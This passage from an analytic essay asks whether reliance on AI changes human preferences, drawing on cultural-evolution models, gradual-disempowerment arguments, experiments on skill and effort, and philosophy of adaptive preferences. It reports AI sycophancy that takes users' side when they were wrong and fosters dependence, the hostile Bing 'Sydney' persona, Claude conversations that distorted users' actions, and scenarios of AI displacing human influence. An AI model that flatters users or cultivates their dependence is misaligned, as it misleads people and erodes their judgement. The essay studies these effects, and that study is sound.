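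The model extends one that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004 to explain how skills build up over generations. In each round, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher, and in the next round everyone learns from the best of them. The model draws each learner's new skill from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that suits the best of several attempts. Its peak lies α below the teacher's skill, so α measures the typical error, and β measures how widely learners differ. If N people learn from the same teacher, then relative to the teacher:

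average skill = −α + 0.577β

best skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI makes copying more accurate but makes the results more alike. In their main comparison, using AI as a complement cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. For example, suppose a group of 100 people has an α of 4 and a β of 1 without AI.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average skill, relative to the teacher | Best skill, relative to the teacher |
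|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Complement | 3.2 | 0.95 | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| Substitute | 2 | 0.5 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Substitute users do best on average in any one round, so other people copy them. The chance that one person copies another's way of using AI depends on the gap in skill between them. If that chance follows the model's formula with a sensitivity of 1, a typical complement user who meets a typical substitute user switches 72% of the time, and the reverse switch happens 28% of the time. At those rates, if substitute users start as 10% of a population and the rest are complement users, substitute use would reach about 90% in ten rounds.

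As the last column shows, substitute use slows progress. Progress depends on the rare learner who beats the teacher, and substitute use makes such learners rarer because it halves the spread among learners. The average rises at the same pace as the best, since everyone learns from the best. If one group had used AI only as a complement from the start and another only as a substitute, the complement group would have the higher average by the second round.

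In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, one population took 18 rounds to overtake the other. Only 10% of people in each population used AI at the start, so most were learning without it at first, which probably explains much of the delay. The simulations also used different starting values (α of 1, β of 0.5 and 1,000 people). With these values, the formula gives a rise in the best skill of 2.74 per round without AI, 2.76 with complement use and 1.37 with substitute use. Complement use therefore makes almost no difference to long-run progress in the paper's own setting, while substitute use halves it.

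Substitute use can also be the better choice in the long run. If α were 10 in the illustration, the group's best skill would decline in every case, but most slowly with substitute use, falling by 2.4 per round compared with 3.1 with complement use and 4.8 without AI. This is most likely for skills that are hard to copy and in which learners make similar mistakes. The paper's example is advanced mathematics.

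### When competition between groups helps

When everyone can copy everyone else, substitute use is the only strategy that survives in the model. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups: one without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. People learned skills only within their group. They copied ways of using AI from their own group 85% of the time, and from anyone in the population the rest of the time. Complement use eventually took over all three groups, because the boundaries held back substitute use long enough for the other groups to see the complement group's greater progress.

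The result depends on strong boundaries between groups. Across 100 runs with somewhat different assumptions, complement use came to dominate only when people copied from their own group more than about 90% of the time. That may be realistic for a profession with its own training and standards, but it is hardly realistic for office workers who swap tips online with people in other countries. As in Gintis's theory of norms, the protection also weakens if most groups use the same few AI systems.

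Zhong and colleagues accept that the model lacks strong empirical support. They also accept that AI might let people go through rounds of learning faster, which could reverse the result. In the illustration, substitute users would keep up if they completed three rounds in the time complement users took for one. The model also assumes that AI only helps people copy other people and makes no discoveries of its own. That assumption is already wrong in some fields. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite the Go program AlphaGo, which played a 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol that hardly any human player would have considered. If AI supplies the best examples to learn from, a group can improve even when its members have become more alike.

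### Reliance without a change in wants

The complement and substitute model represents skill but not a desire to depend on AI. Its substitute users have no attachment to AI, so they would probably switch as soon as they met someone who did better without it.

Two related models show how people could get stuck relying on AI without coming to want it more. In Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, the value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while AI-assisted work has a fixed value b. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy those whose work is worth more. A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, lowering b to just under 1 doesn't undo the change, because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill,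 so their work is poor and few people copy them.

The population returns to unaided work only if each such holdout converts, on average, more than one other person before giving up. In one of Lambiotte's examples, this requires b to fall below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn the skill twice as fast. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast people lose the skill. So a few years of low prices could leave people reliant on AI long after prices rise again.

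In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for using AI that grows as more people use it, because users' work becomes less original. In a simplified version of their model, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 and reverses only when the benefit falls to 0.325. This result complicates Zhong and colleagues' recommendation to train more varied AI models. Variety preserves the differences that progress depends on, but it also removes a reason to stop using AI, which makes widespread adoption harder to reverse.

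The people in these models depend on AI, but they may still want to work unaided, in which case the preferences that alignment aims to serve haven't changed. The faster an AI system helped them relearn their skills, the easier it would be for the whole population to return to working unaided.

Values could still change later. Children who grow up where nobody writes unaided may never see a reason to try, and Simon's docile learners pick up goals from the same sources as skills. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that such a change would be hidden, because people judge their culture by standards they got from it. A cultural shift driven by AI therefore "presents itself as a change in what humans want", and nobody feels a loss that would make them resist.

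That argument is convincing once a change has reached everyone. Before then, people who grew up earlier or elsewhere still have the old standards and can object. Many users in the Elon University poll are already uneasy about their own dependence. The argument is stronger for their grandchildren, who might have no one left to compare themselves with.

### Culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why culture has so far served people tolerably well and why AI might change that. It treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to carry it. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ones could also spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but only up to a point, because a community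 ruined by a practice would stop passing it on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

Even with earlier technologies, culture still depended on people to spread. A printing press copies a pamphlet, but a person has to write it and other people have to want to read it. AI can write, recommend, summarise and respond, so in principle it could take over every role that people play in spreading culture. An ideology that AI systems repeated to each other could outlast the human communities it damaged. Cultural selection might also favour ideas that AI systems can easily process and pass on.

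Kulveit and colleagues expect people to come to rely on AI for ordinary reasons. AI offers patience and affection that are scarce among people, it produces stories and songs cheaply, and going without it becomes harder as more people use it. AI could also speed up cultural change by testing many versions of a message to identify the one that is hardest to resist, which would leave societies less time to learn what is bad for them.

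Kulveit and colleagues' example of culture adapting to machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. They acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. It is also weak evidence that culture can function without people, because it spread through users who found it fascinating, and developers now usually train their models not to imitate it.

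People might lose influence well before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the teams' output expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, and the teams win because they are faster, those values will spread even though a person took part each time. A full loss of human influence requires much more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. This objection applies especially to the cultural scenario, because culture keeps some of its old protection as long as it depends on people for anything important.

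In discussing the economy, Kulveit and colleagues imagine people living "like cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. People could lose influence in this way and hate it, so their preferences need not change. Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of culture is more relevant to changed preferences. They note that many earlier cultures would have found it wrong or incomprehensible to treat individual freedom as a main source of meaning, as the modern West does. If culture could create that value, a different culture could presumably weaken it.

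### Are people domesticating AI?

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is the domesticated party because developers control its reproduction, deciding which systems to build, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself and outcompeting its rivals. The two philosophers were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. They reply that breeding can produce the opposite, as it did when people bred dogs to be meek and obedient.

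Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly expects AI to be submissive, even to the point of flattery, because people keep an AI system only if it is useful to them. Living things, by contrast, evolved to keep themselves alive and compete for resources.

Neither work concludes that AI is safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have also bred dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI to kill. They think AI would be very dangerous if it went feral, copying itself without human supervision. Heylighen worries that a submissive system will agree with users' unhealthy beliefs and make those beliefs more extreme.

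The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with domestication too reassuring. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. Even if developers select for docility, they argue, the platforms that use the models may select for whatever keeps people's attention. They also ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people are still doing the selecting in such cases, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. This is a good answer to the charge that AI is evolving selfishness. The most important point for human preferences, which his reply concedes, is that cigarettes changed what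 millions of smokers wanted even though tobacco companies had complete control over the product.

People can control how AI reproduces and still be changed by it, as farmers were by cattle. Farmers chose which cattle bred, so by Boudry and Friederich's test only the cattle were domesticated, but dairying also changed the farmers' genes.

Building the AI that users want can even drive the change in their preferences. Suppose 60% of users want an assistant that does their work for them and 40% want one that teaches them to do it. The developer builds what the majority wants. If 5% of the remaining minority get used to it and change their minds each year, the minority falls from 40% to 24% in ten years. This happens even though people approved every release and the developer always followed the majority. Han and colleagues describe training on human feedback as a possible form of cultural selection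 on AI. In this example, selection also acts on users' preferences, because the AI they chose changes what they will choose next.

The two views do conflict about the future. Boudry and Friederich, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think people have been steering their culture more deliberately for centuries, by codifying laws and languages that once just evolved. They expect intelligence to keep replacing blind selection. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to steer less, as the pressure to adopt AI grows faster than their ability to judge its effects. In the model of complement and substitute use, deliberate steering would have to get people to make the choice that is better for the group, even though each person gives up something in every round by making it. Schools and professions already require such sacrifices, for example when they ban calculators from some exams.

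If people do domesticate AI, they are most likely to come to prefer being provided for rather than being guided, because a submissive assistant gives its user no practice in taking orders. The user is like an aristocrat whose servants cook, clean and drive, and who never wants to learn these skills but would be outraged if the servants gave instructions. An assistant that people trust to make decisions for them, about their health or career, would encourage something closer to docility. The same product can play both roles, so which preference spreads may depend on what people mostly use it for.

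### What earlier technologies did to values

The plough seems to have changed people's values. It takes more upper-body strength than a hoe, which gave men an advantage in the fields, and women in ploughing societies did more of their work at home. In 2013 the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn reported that, where people's ancestors had farmed with ploughs, fewer women now work outside the home and attitudes to women are less equal. They found the same pattern among the children of immigrants to Europe and the United States, whose families had left those countries and no longer used ploughs. Societies that adopted the plough may have differed in other ways, but the economists found similar results when they compared places by whether the local climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing. The norm about who should do which work apparently persisted after people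 stopped using the tool that encouraged it. However, people had used ploughs for many centuries, so this is not evidence that values can change within a few years.

Washing machines seem to have had a different effect. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household appliances made housework less exhausting but did not give American housewives much more free time, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. People let machines do the hard part but still thought they ought to keep their homes clean.

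The clearest evidence on satellite navigation concerns ability. Lambiotte cites studies that link habitual use to a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers. That link doesn't show whether those drivers care less about knowing their way around.

People can keep valuing a skill after machines surpass them at it, and chess is the strongest example. Computers have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s, yet millions of people still want to find the moves themselves. Players study with computers, but taking a computer's advice during a game is cheating. By contrast, schools still teach long division, but hardly any adult feels obliged to do it by hand.

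The difference is probably that people play chess for its own sake, whereas they do long division to get the answer. If so, AI will change norms fastest where people care only about the result, as with tax returns. A letter to a bereaved friend is more like chess, because the friend values the effort of writing it and would value the letter less on learning that an AI wrote it. But people learn to enjoy some activities only after having to do them for a practical reason. Many keen cooks, for example, started because they had to feed themselves. If AI removes the practical reason, fewer people may discover that they like the activity, even though nobody who already enjoys it has changed their mind.

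## Changes seen in people who use AI today

Researchers have begun to measure how reliance on AI changes people, mostly in experiments lasting from 15 minutes to four weeks. People who rely on AI may get worse at a task, try less hard at it, stop checking the AI's answers, or come to want someone else to do it. Only the last is a change in preference, though the others could lead to it.

### Skill

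The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to help spot adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done there without AI before and after the change. According to The ASCO Post, the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022 and covered 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network).

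The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and busier doctors may miss more. A few months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they had got used to the AI's prompts.

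Trials of learning give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes three that gave some people access to AI at random:

- Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster.
- Contractor and Reyes found a benefit. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to put the average person above about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain was still there a week later.
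- Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or to their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the task for its own sake. With 117 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

The way people used the AI may explain some of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. But people chose how to use the AI, and stronger learners may be more likely to ask for explanations. A trial by Bastani and others in high-school mathematics is better evidence, because the researchers varied the AI itself. Practising with GPT-4 made students do worse when they later worked without it,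 but a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

People's results with AI are also a poor guide to what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. A forecast based on second-phase scores overestimated how well AI users would do in the third. AI had raised the second-phase scores, so the overestimate doesn't show that participants lost any skill. But it does mean that people who always work with AI could lose a skill without anyone noticing, including themselves.

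### Effort

Skill and effort may change independently of each other. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured both in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, one group worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could get the correct answer by asking, while a control group had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants who skipped a problem had apparently chosen not to try. The second experiment repeated the first with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension. The table gives the results for the last three questions, after the AI was removed.

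| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could use AI to solve them. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing people before any of them had AI. The AI group still solved fewer problems, but the difference in skipping shrank to three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The difference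 in skipping was clearer in the reading experiment, though that was the smallest of the three.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% among those who had asked for hints. Both sets of people had done about equally well on the test beforehand. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so impatience could have led some people both to ask for answers and to skip problems.

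Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, making work without AI feel harder. If so, AI affects motivation as well as skill. But the participants earned nothing extra for solving a problem. They also used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade by the next morning. People who give up sooner do not necessarily want help, as the experiments with dogs and wolves showed. The researchers did not ask participants who skipped problems whether they would have preferred to have the AI back or to find the problems easier.

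Interviews suggest that some people still value working without AI after losing the confidence, and perhaps the skill, to do it. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), five students on introductory programming courses described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI available. One recognised that working independently would make them more competent, but felt too dependent on AI to do it.

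### Trust in one's own judgement

In experiments, people who defer to AI often become more rather than less confident in themselves, because they adopt the AI's answer as their own or the AI tells them they are right.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking an AI, and controlled whether its advice was correct. Good advice raised people's scores, and bad advice lowered them below those of people with no AI. People who consulted the AI also became more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own judgement. It closely resembles docility in Simon's sense and can be reasonable for the same reasons. *AI advice suppresses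 people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less ready to admit ignorance after AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate.

Confidence can also come from flattery. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users or praise them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

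The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o, in a single conversation of eight rounds. Afterwards, people who had talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves as about 25% more in the right than people who had talked to a critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. They trusted the AI more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This is the main evidence that sycophancy encourages dependence, and it relies on what people said they would do after one conversation. The researchers had also instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the gap may come from some users disliking being told off.

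The longer version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* adds an experiment in which 801 people read a reply to an imagined dispute. Some believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. This belief made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their judgement. People seem to be about as open to flattery from a person as from an AI, but the AI is available at any hour and, in these tests, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

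*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

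A much smaller set of users treated Claude as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor. The next most common arrangement reversed the roles, and users had Claude call them by titles such as "Master". Those users acted more like an aristocrat with servants than a domestic animal.

*Who's in Charge?* can't show that Claude changed anyone, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and didn't know what the users were like before. Signs of distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to conversations in general. The paper suggests that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or that people have "a robust human desire to defer". If they have always had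 that desire, AI may be satisfying it without having created it.

### What people want from AI

Two randomised trials lasted long enough to look for changes in what people want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI were still slightly more inclined to take such matters to friends and family than to the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral AI. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, which means the average person with the sycophantic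 AI scored lower on each measure than about 58% of those with the neutral AI. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

The first result may not reflect any change in what people want. The researchers asked participants about the AI they had been using, and people who already like flattery will be keener to return to an AI that flatters them. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions briefly, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. So most people seem to like flattery from the start. The difference in the main trial also appeared early and then persisted, which is what we would expect if tastes stayed the same and only the AI differed.

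The lower satisfaction with other people is better evidence of a change, because the researchers hadn't altered participants' friends or relatives. Their analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the AI came close to making people feel as well understood as their friends and family did. Some participants may have raised their standards for human company. But the researchers labelled this measure exploratory in advance, so another trial needs to confirm the result.

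In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure wanting separately from liking. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can crave something they enjoy less and less. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

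At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But the difference in attachment grew from week to week. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also finished the month about 6 points more interested in AI companionship, after the researchers adjusted for their interest at the start. In a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, the version had no clear effect on their interest a month later.

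Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants in the four-week trial showed signs of dependence, meaning that their attachment rose while their enjoyment fell. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of dependence, because a quarter of people would fit the description by chance if attachment and enjoyment each rose or fell at random. The difference between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11 for people who also talked about emotional subjects rather than politics.

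Sadness at the end of conversations also rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the rise may partly reflect an ordinary dislike of endings. Warm AI briefly improved people's mood after conversations but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

Both trials mainly compare one kind of AI with another, so they provide little evidence about how people who use AI come to differ from people who don't. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked each of 289 Americans about nine everyday tasks, such as booking travel or managing money. People who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it than people who hadn't. Using AI may have encouraged them to delegate, but people who like delegating may also be the first to try AI. A trial that gave AI to some people at random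 could separate the two explanations.

Many survey respondents wanted AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. This is closer to wanting AI to provide for them than wanting it to guide them. Those who worried that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, as we would expect if people protect the activities they value for their own sake.

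Even people who depend heavily on AI may not prefer it to the alternatives. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults associate dependence with using chatbots habitually and in every setting, appropriate or not. One said they "use AI for support when no humans are available", which suggests that this person would rather turn to a human.

### Tastes

AI might also narrow people's tastes by choosing for them. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed, and compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. Without information about the user, GPT-4o favoured popular pages, which made the selection 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive. With a profile of the user, it favoured popular pages less but concentrated its choices on fewer topics.

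In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150 items. AI without a profile made far more conventional selections than the people did. AI with a profile made more distinctive selections than the people did, but its selections covered a narrower range than those of AI without a profile.

These results describe the AI's choices, not changes in the users. Some participants saw a catalogue that AI had ordered for them, with every item still available, and the ordering had almost no effect on what they picked. People's tastes might narrow later if they only saw what an AI had chosen. To find out, researchers would have to let AI choose for people for some months and then see what they picked for themselves.

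Even less evidence supports a suggestion by Ozturkcan and others, in *AI & Society*, that people who often deal with customer-service robots may drop their quirks and become more predictable because the robots respond better to predictable behaviour. The paper is entirely theoretical and involved no tests on people, according to Nield (2026) in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*.

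### Lost ability or changed preference

According to premise 3 of the opening argument, reliance on AI changes what people want, not only what they can do. The studies of skill don't support this. Nothing suggests that the Polish doctors cared less about finding adenomas, and an engineer who does badly on a quiz may wish they had learned more. Similarly, the users in Elon University's poll who feel too dependent on language models presumably still value independence, since they worry about being dependent.

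The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides the best evidence for the premise. It measured people's interest in AI companionship before and after they used an AI, and found that the change depended on which AI they had used. But wanting an AI's company doesn't show that people want it to run their lives, just as the tame foxes' interest in people didn't show that the foxes wanted to be fed.

Another result from the same trial comes closer to measuring a preference for guidance. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on its advice or information. After one week, people who talked about emotional subjects scored 7 points higher than those who talked about politics, and after four weeks the gap was 10 points. Personal conversations produce more advice to act on, which could explain a constant gap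 but less easily a growing one. The measure also combines what people wanted with what they did, so we can't tell which of them grew.

None of these studies tested whether people would still choose to depend on AI if doing without it left them no worse off. A longer trial could test this. Researchers might recruit adults who manage their own household budgets and randomly assign them to an AI that does the budgeting, an AI that teaches it, or no AI. After a year, the researchers would retrain everyone until all three groups could budget equally well and quickly without help. Each person would then choose whether to do the next three months' budgeting themselves or give it to an AI that did it equally well. The researchers would pay those who did it themselves for their time, so that neither choice left anyone worse off.

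Budgeting is dull, so many people in every group would probably hand it over to the AI. The trial should therefore compare how often people choose the AI after a year of having it do their budget with how often people who had no AI choose it. If both groups chose it equally often, the year of AI use had changed their skill at most. If the first group chose it more often, that year had probably changed what they wanted. With about 400 people in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effects in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

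The trial should also ask participants who they want to make their spending decisions, since someone may gladly hand over the arithmetic but not the choice between a holiday and a new boiler. Asking both questions again six months later would show whether any difference was just a habit that wore off. The retraining weakens the design, because people who had stopped budgeting would need more of it, and the extra practice might itself revive their interest in budgeting or put them off it.

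Even a year-long trial would involve adults who learned to budget before they had AI. People who have never managed without it might choose differently, and retraining them as adults could not reproduce a childhood without AI. To study them, researchers would need to follow children whose schools introduced AI at different times and offer them the same choice as adults.

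## When a preference for dependence should not be taken at face value

Premise 4 of the opening argument holds that some of the wants people acquire by relying on AI have a weaker claim to guide what AI does. Writing on alignment already raises similar doubts. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns against serving the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, partly because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) asks how an AI system should help someone whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. The problem is older than AI, and philosophers have mostly discussed it in relation to poverty and the position of women.

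### What might be wrong with an adaptive preference

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) used the story to argue against the utilitarian idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster called such preferences adaptive.

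Elster locates the fault in how the preference formed. The change relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and it happens "behind the back" of the person, a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. A monk who deliberately trains himself to want less has not adapted in this sense. It also doesn't matter whether the grapes would have been good for the fox, because Elster's notion does not refer to an objective standard of well-being, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out.

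The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who have been deprived for so long that they expect very little. He cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, though there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* contrasts this self-abnegation with the rationalising after the event that Elster described.

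The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges a preference by what it is for. She describes poor women in India who stayed with violent husbands. One, Vasanti, thought the abuse painful and bad, but also "part of women's lot in life". Nussbaum compares such preferences with a list of things everyone needs for a decent life, including bodily safety and the ability to plan one's own life. She gives little weight to a preference for going without them, however it arose.

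Serene Khader combines the two concerns. In her account, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. She denies that people with such preferences must lack autonomy. For example, a mother who eats last so that her children can eat may be reasoning very well about terrible options.

These accounts differ in which cases of dependence on AI they cover. Suppose a translator loses her work to AI and persuades herself that translating was always dull. Elster's account covers her but not her grandchildren, who never wanted to translate. Nussbaum's covers the grandchildren if they have also lost interest in planning their own lives. Khader's may not, because they grew up safe and well fed. It covers them only if a life without decisions falls short of basic flourishing, which is hard to settle from the literature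 on poverty because the people it describes usually lack food or safety as well as control over their lives.

### Contentment under someone else's power

Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (*The Monist*, 1973) gives the best-known example of a suspect preference for dependence. Hill describes a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She doesn't do this in exchange for his deference on other matters. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

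She does all this willingly, which is a problem for some theories of autonomy. On Harry Frankfurt's theory, a preference is a person's own if they identify with it wholeheartedly, as she seems to. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, asks how an account of choice can "explain the choice not to choose". Hill argues that the wife lacks self-respect because she doesn't treat herself as her husband's moral equal. This criticism would hold even if she were happy and nobody had pressured her.

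Defenders of American slavery also appealed to contentment. *When Autonomy Breaks* quotes George Fitzhugh, who claimed in 1857 that the slaves of the South were the happiest people in the world. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had already explained that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". This rebuts Fitzhugh's evidence but doesn't address the case of a slave who really was content. *When Autonomy Breaks* argues that nobody in captivity can be truly happy. This seems too convenient, and AI could presumably make dependent people far more comfortable than any slave owner did. A better reply is that a slave's contentment did not limit the owner's power to sell the slave's children at any time.

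Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, discusses a master who has the power to interfere with a slave but is too kind to use it. The slave does as they please, but only because the master lets them. Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them, and calls this domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that the master may even control the slave without doing anything, since slaves tend to adjust their conduct to what they think the master wants. Not everyone gives this kind of unfreedom so much importance, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, responds to a recent challenge from the philosopher Niko Kolodny.

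Pettit also borrows an argument from Isaiah Berlin to show why contentment doesn't make people free. If freedom meant only that nothing stops people from doing what they want, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison.

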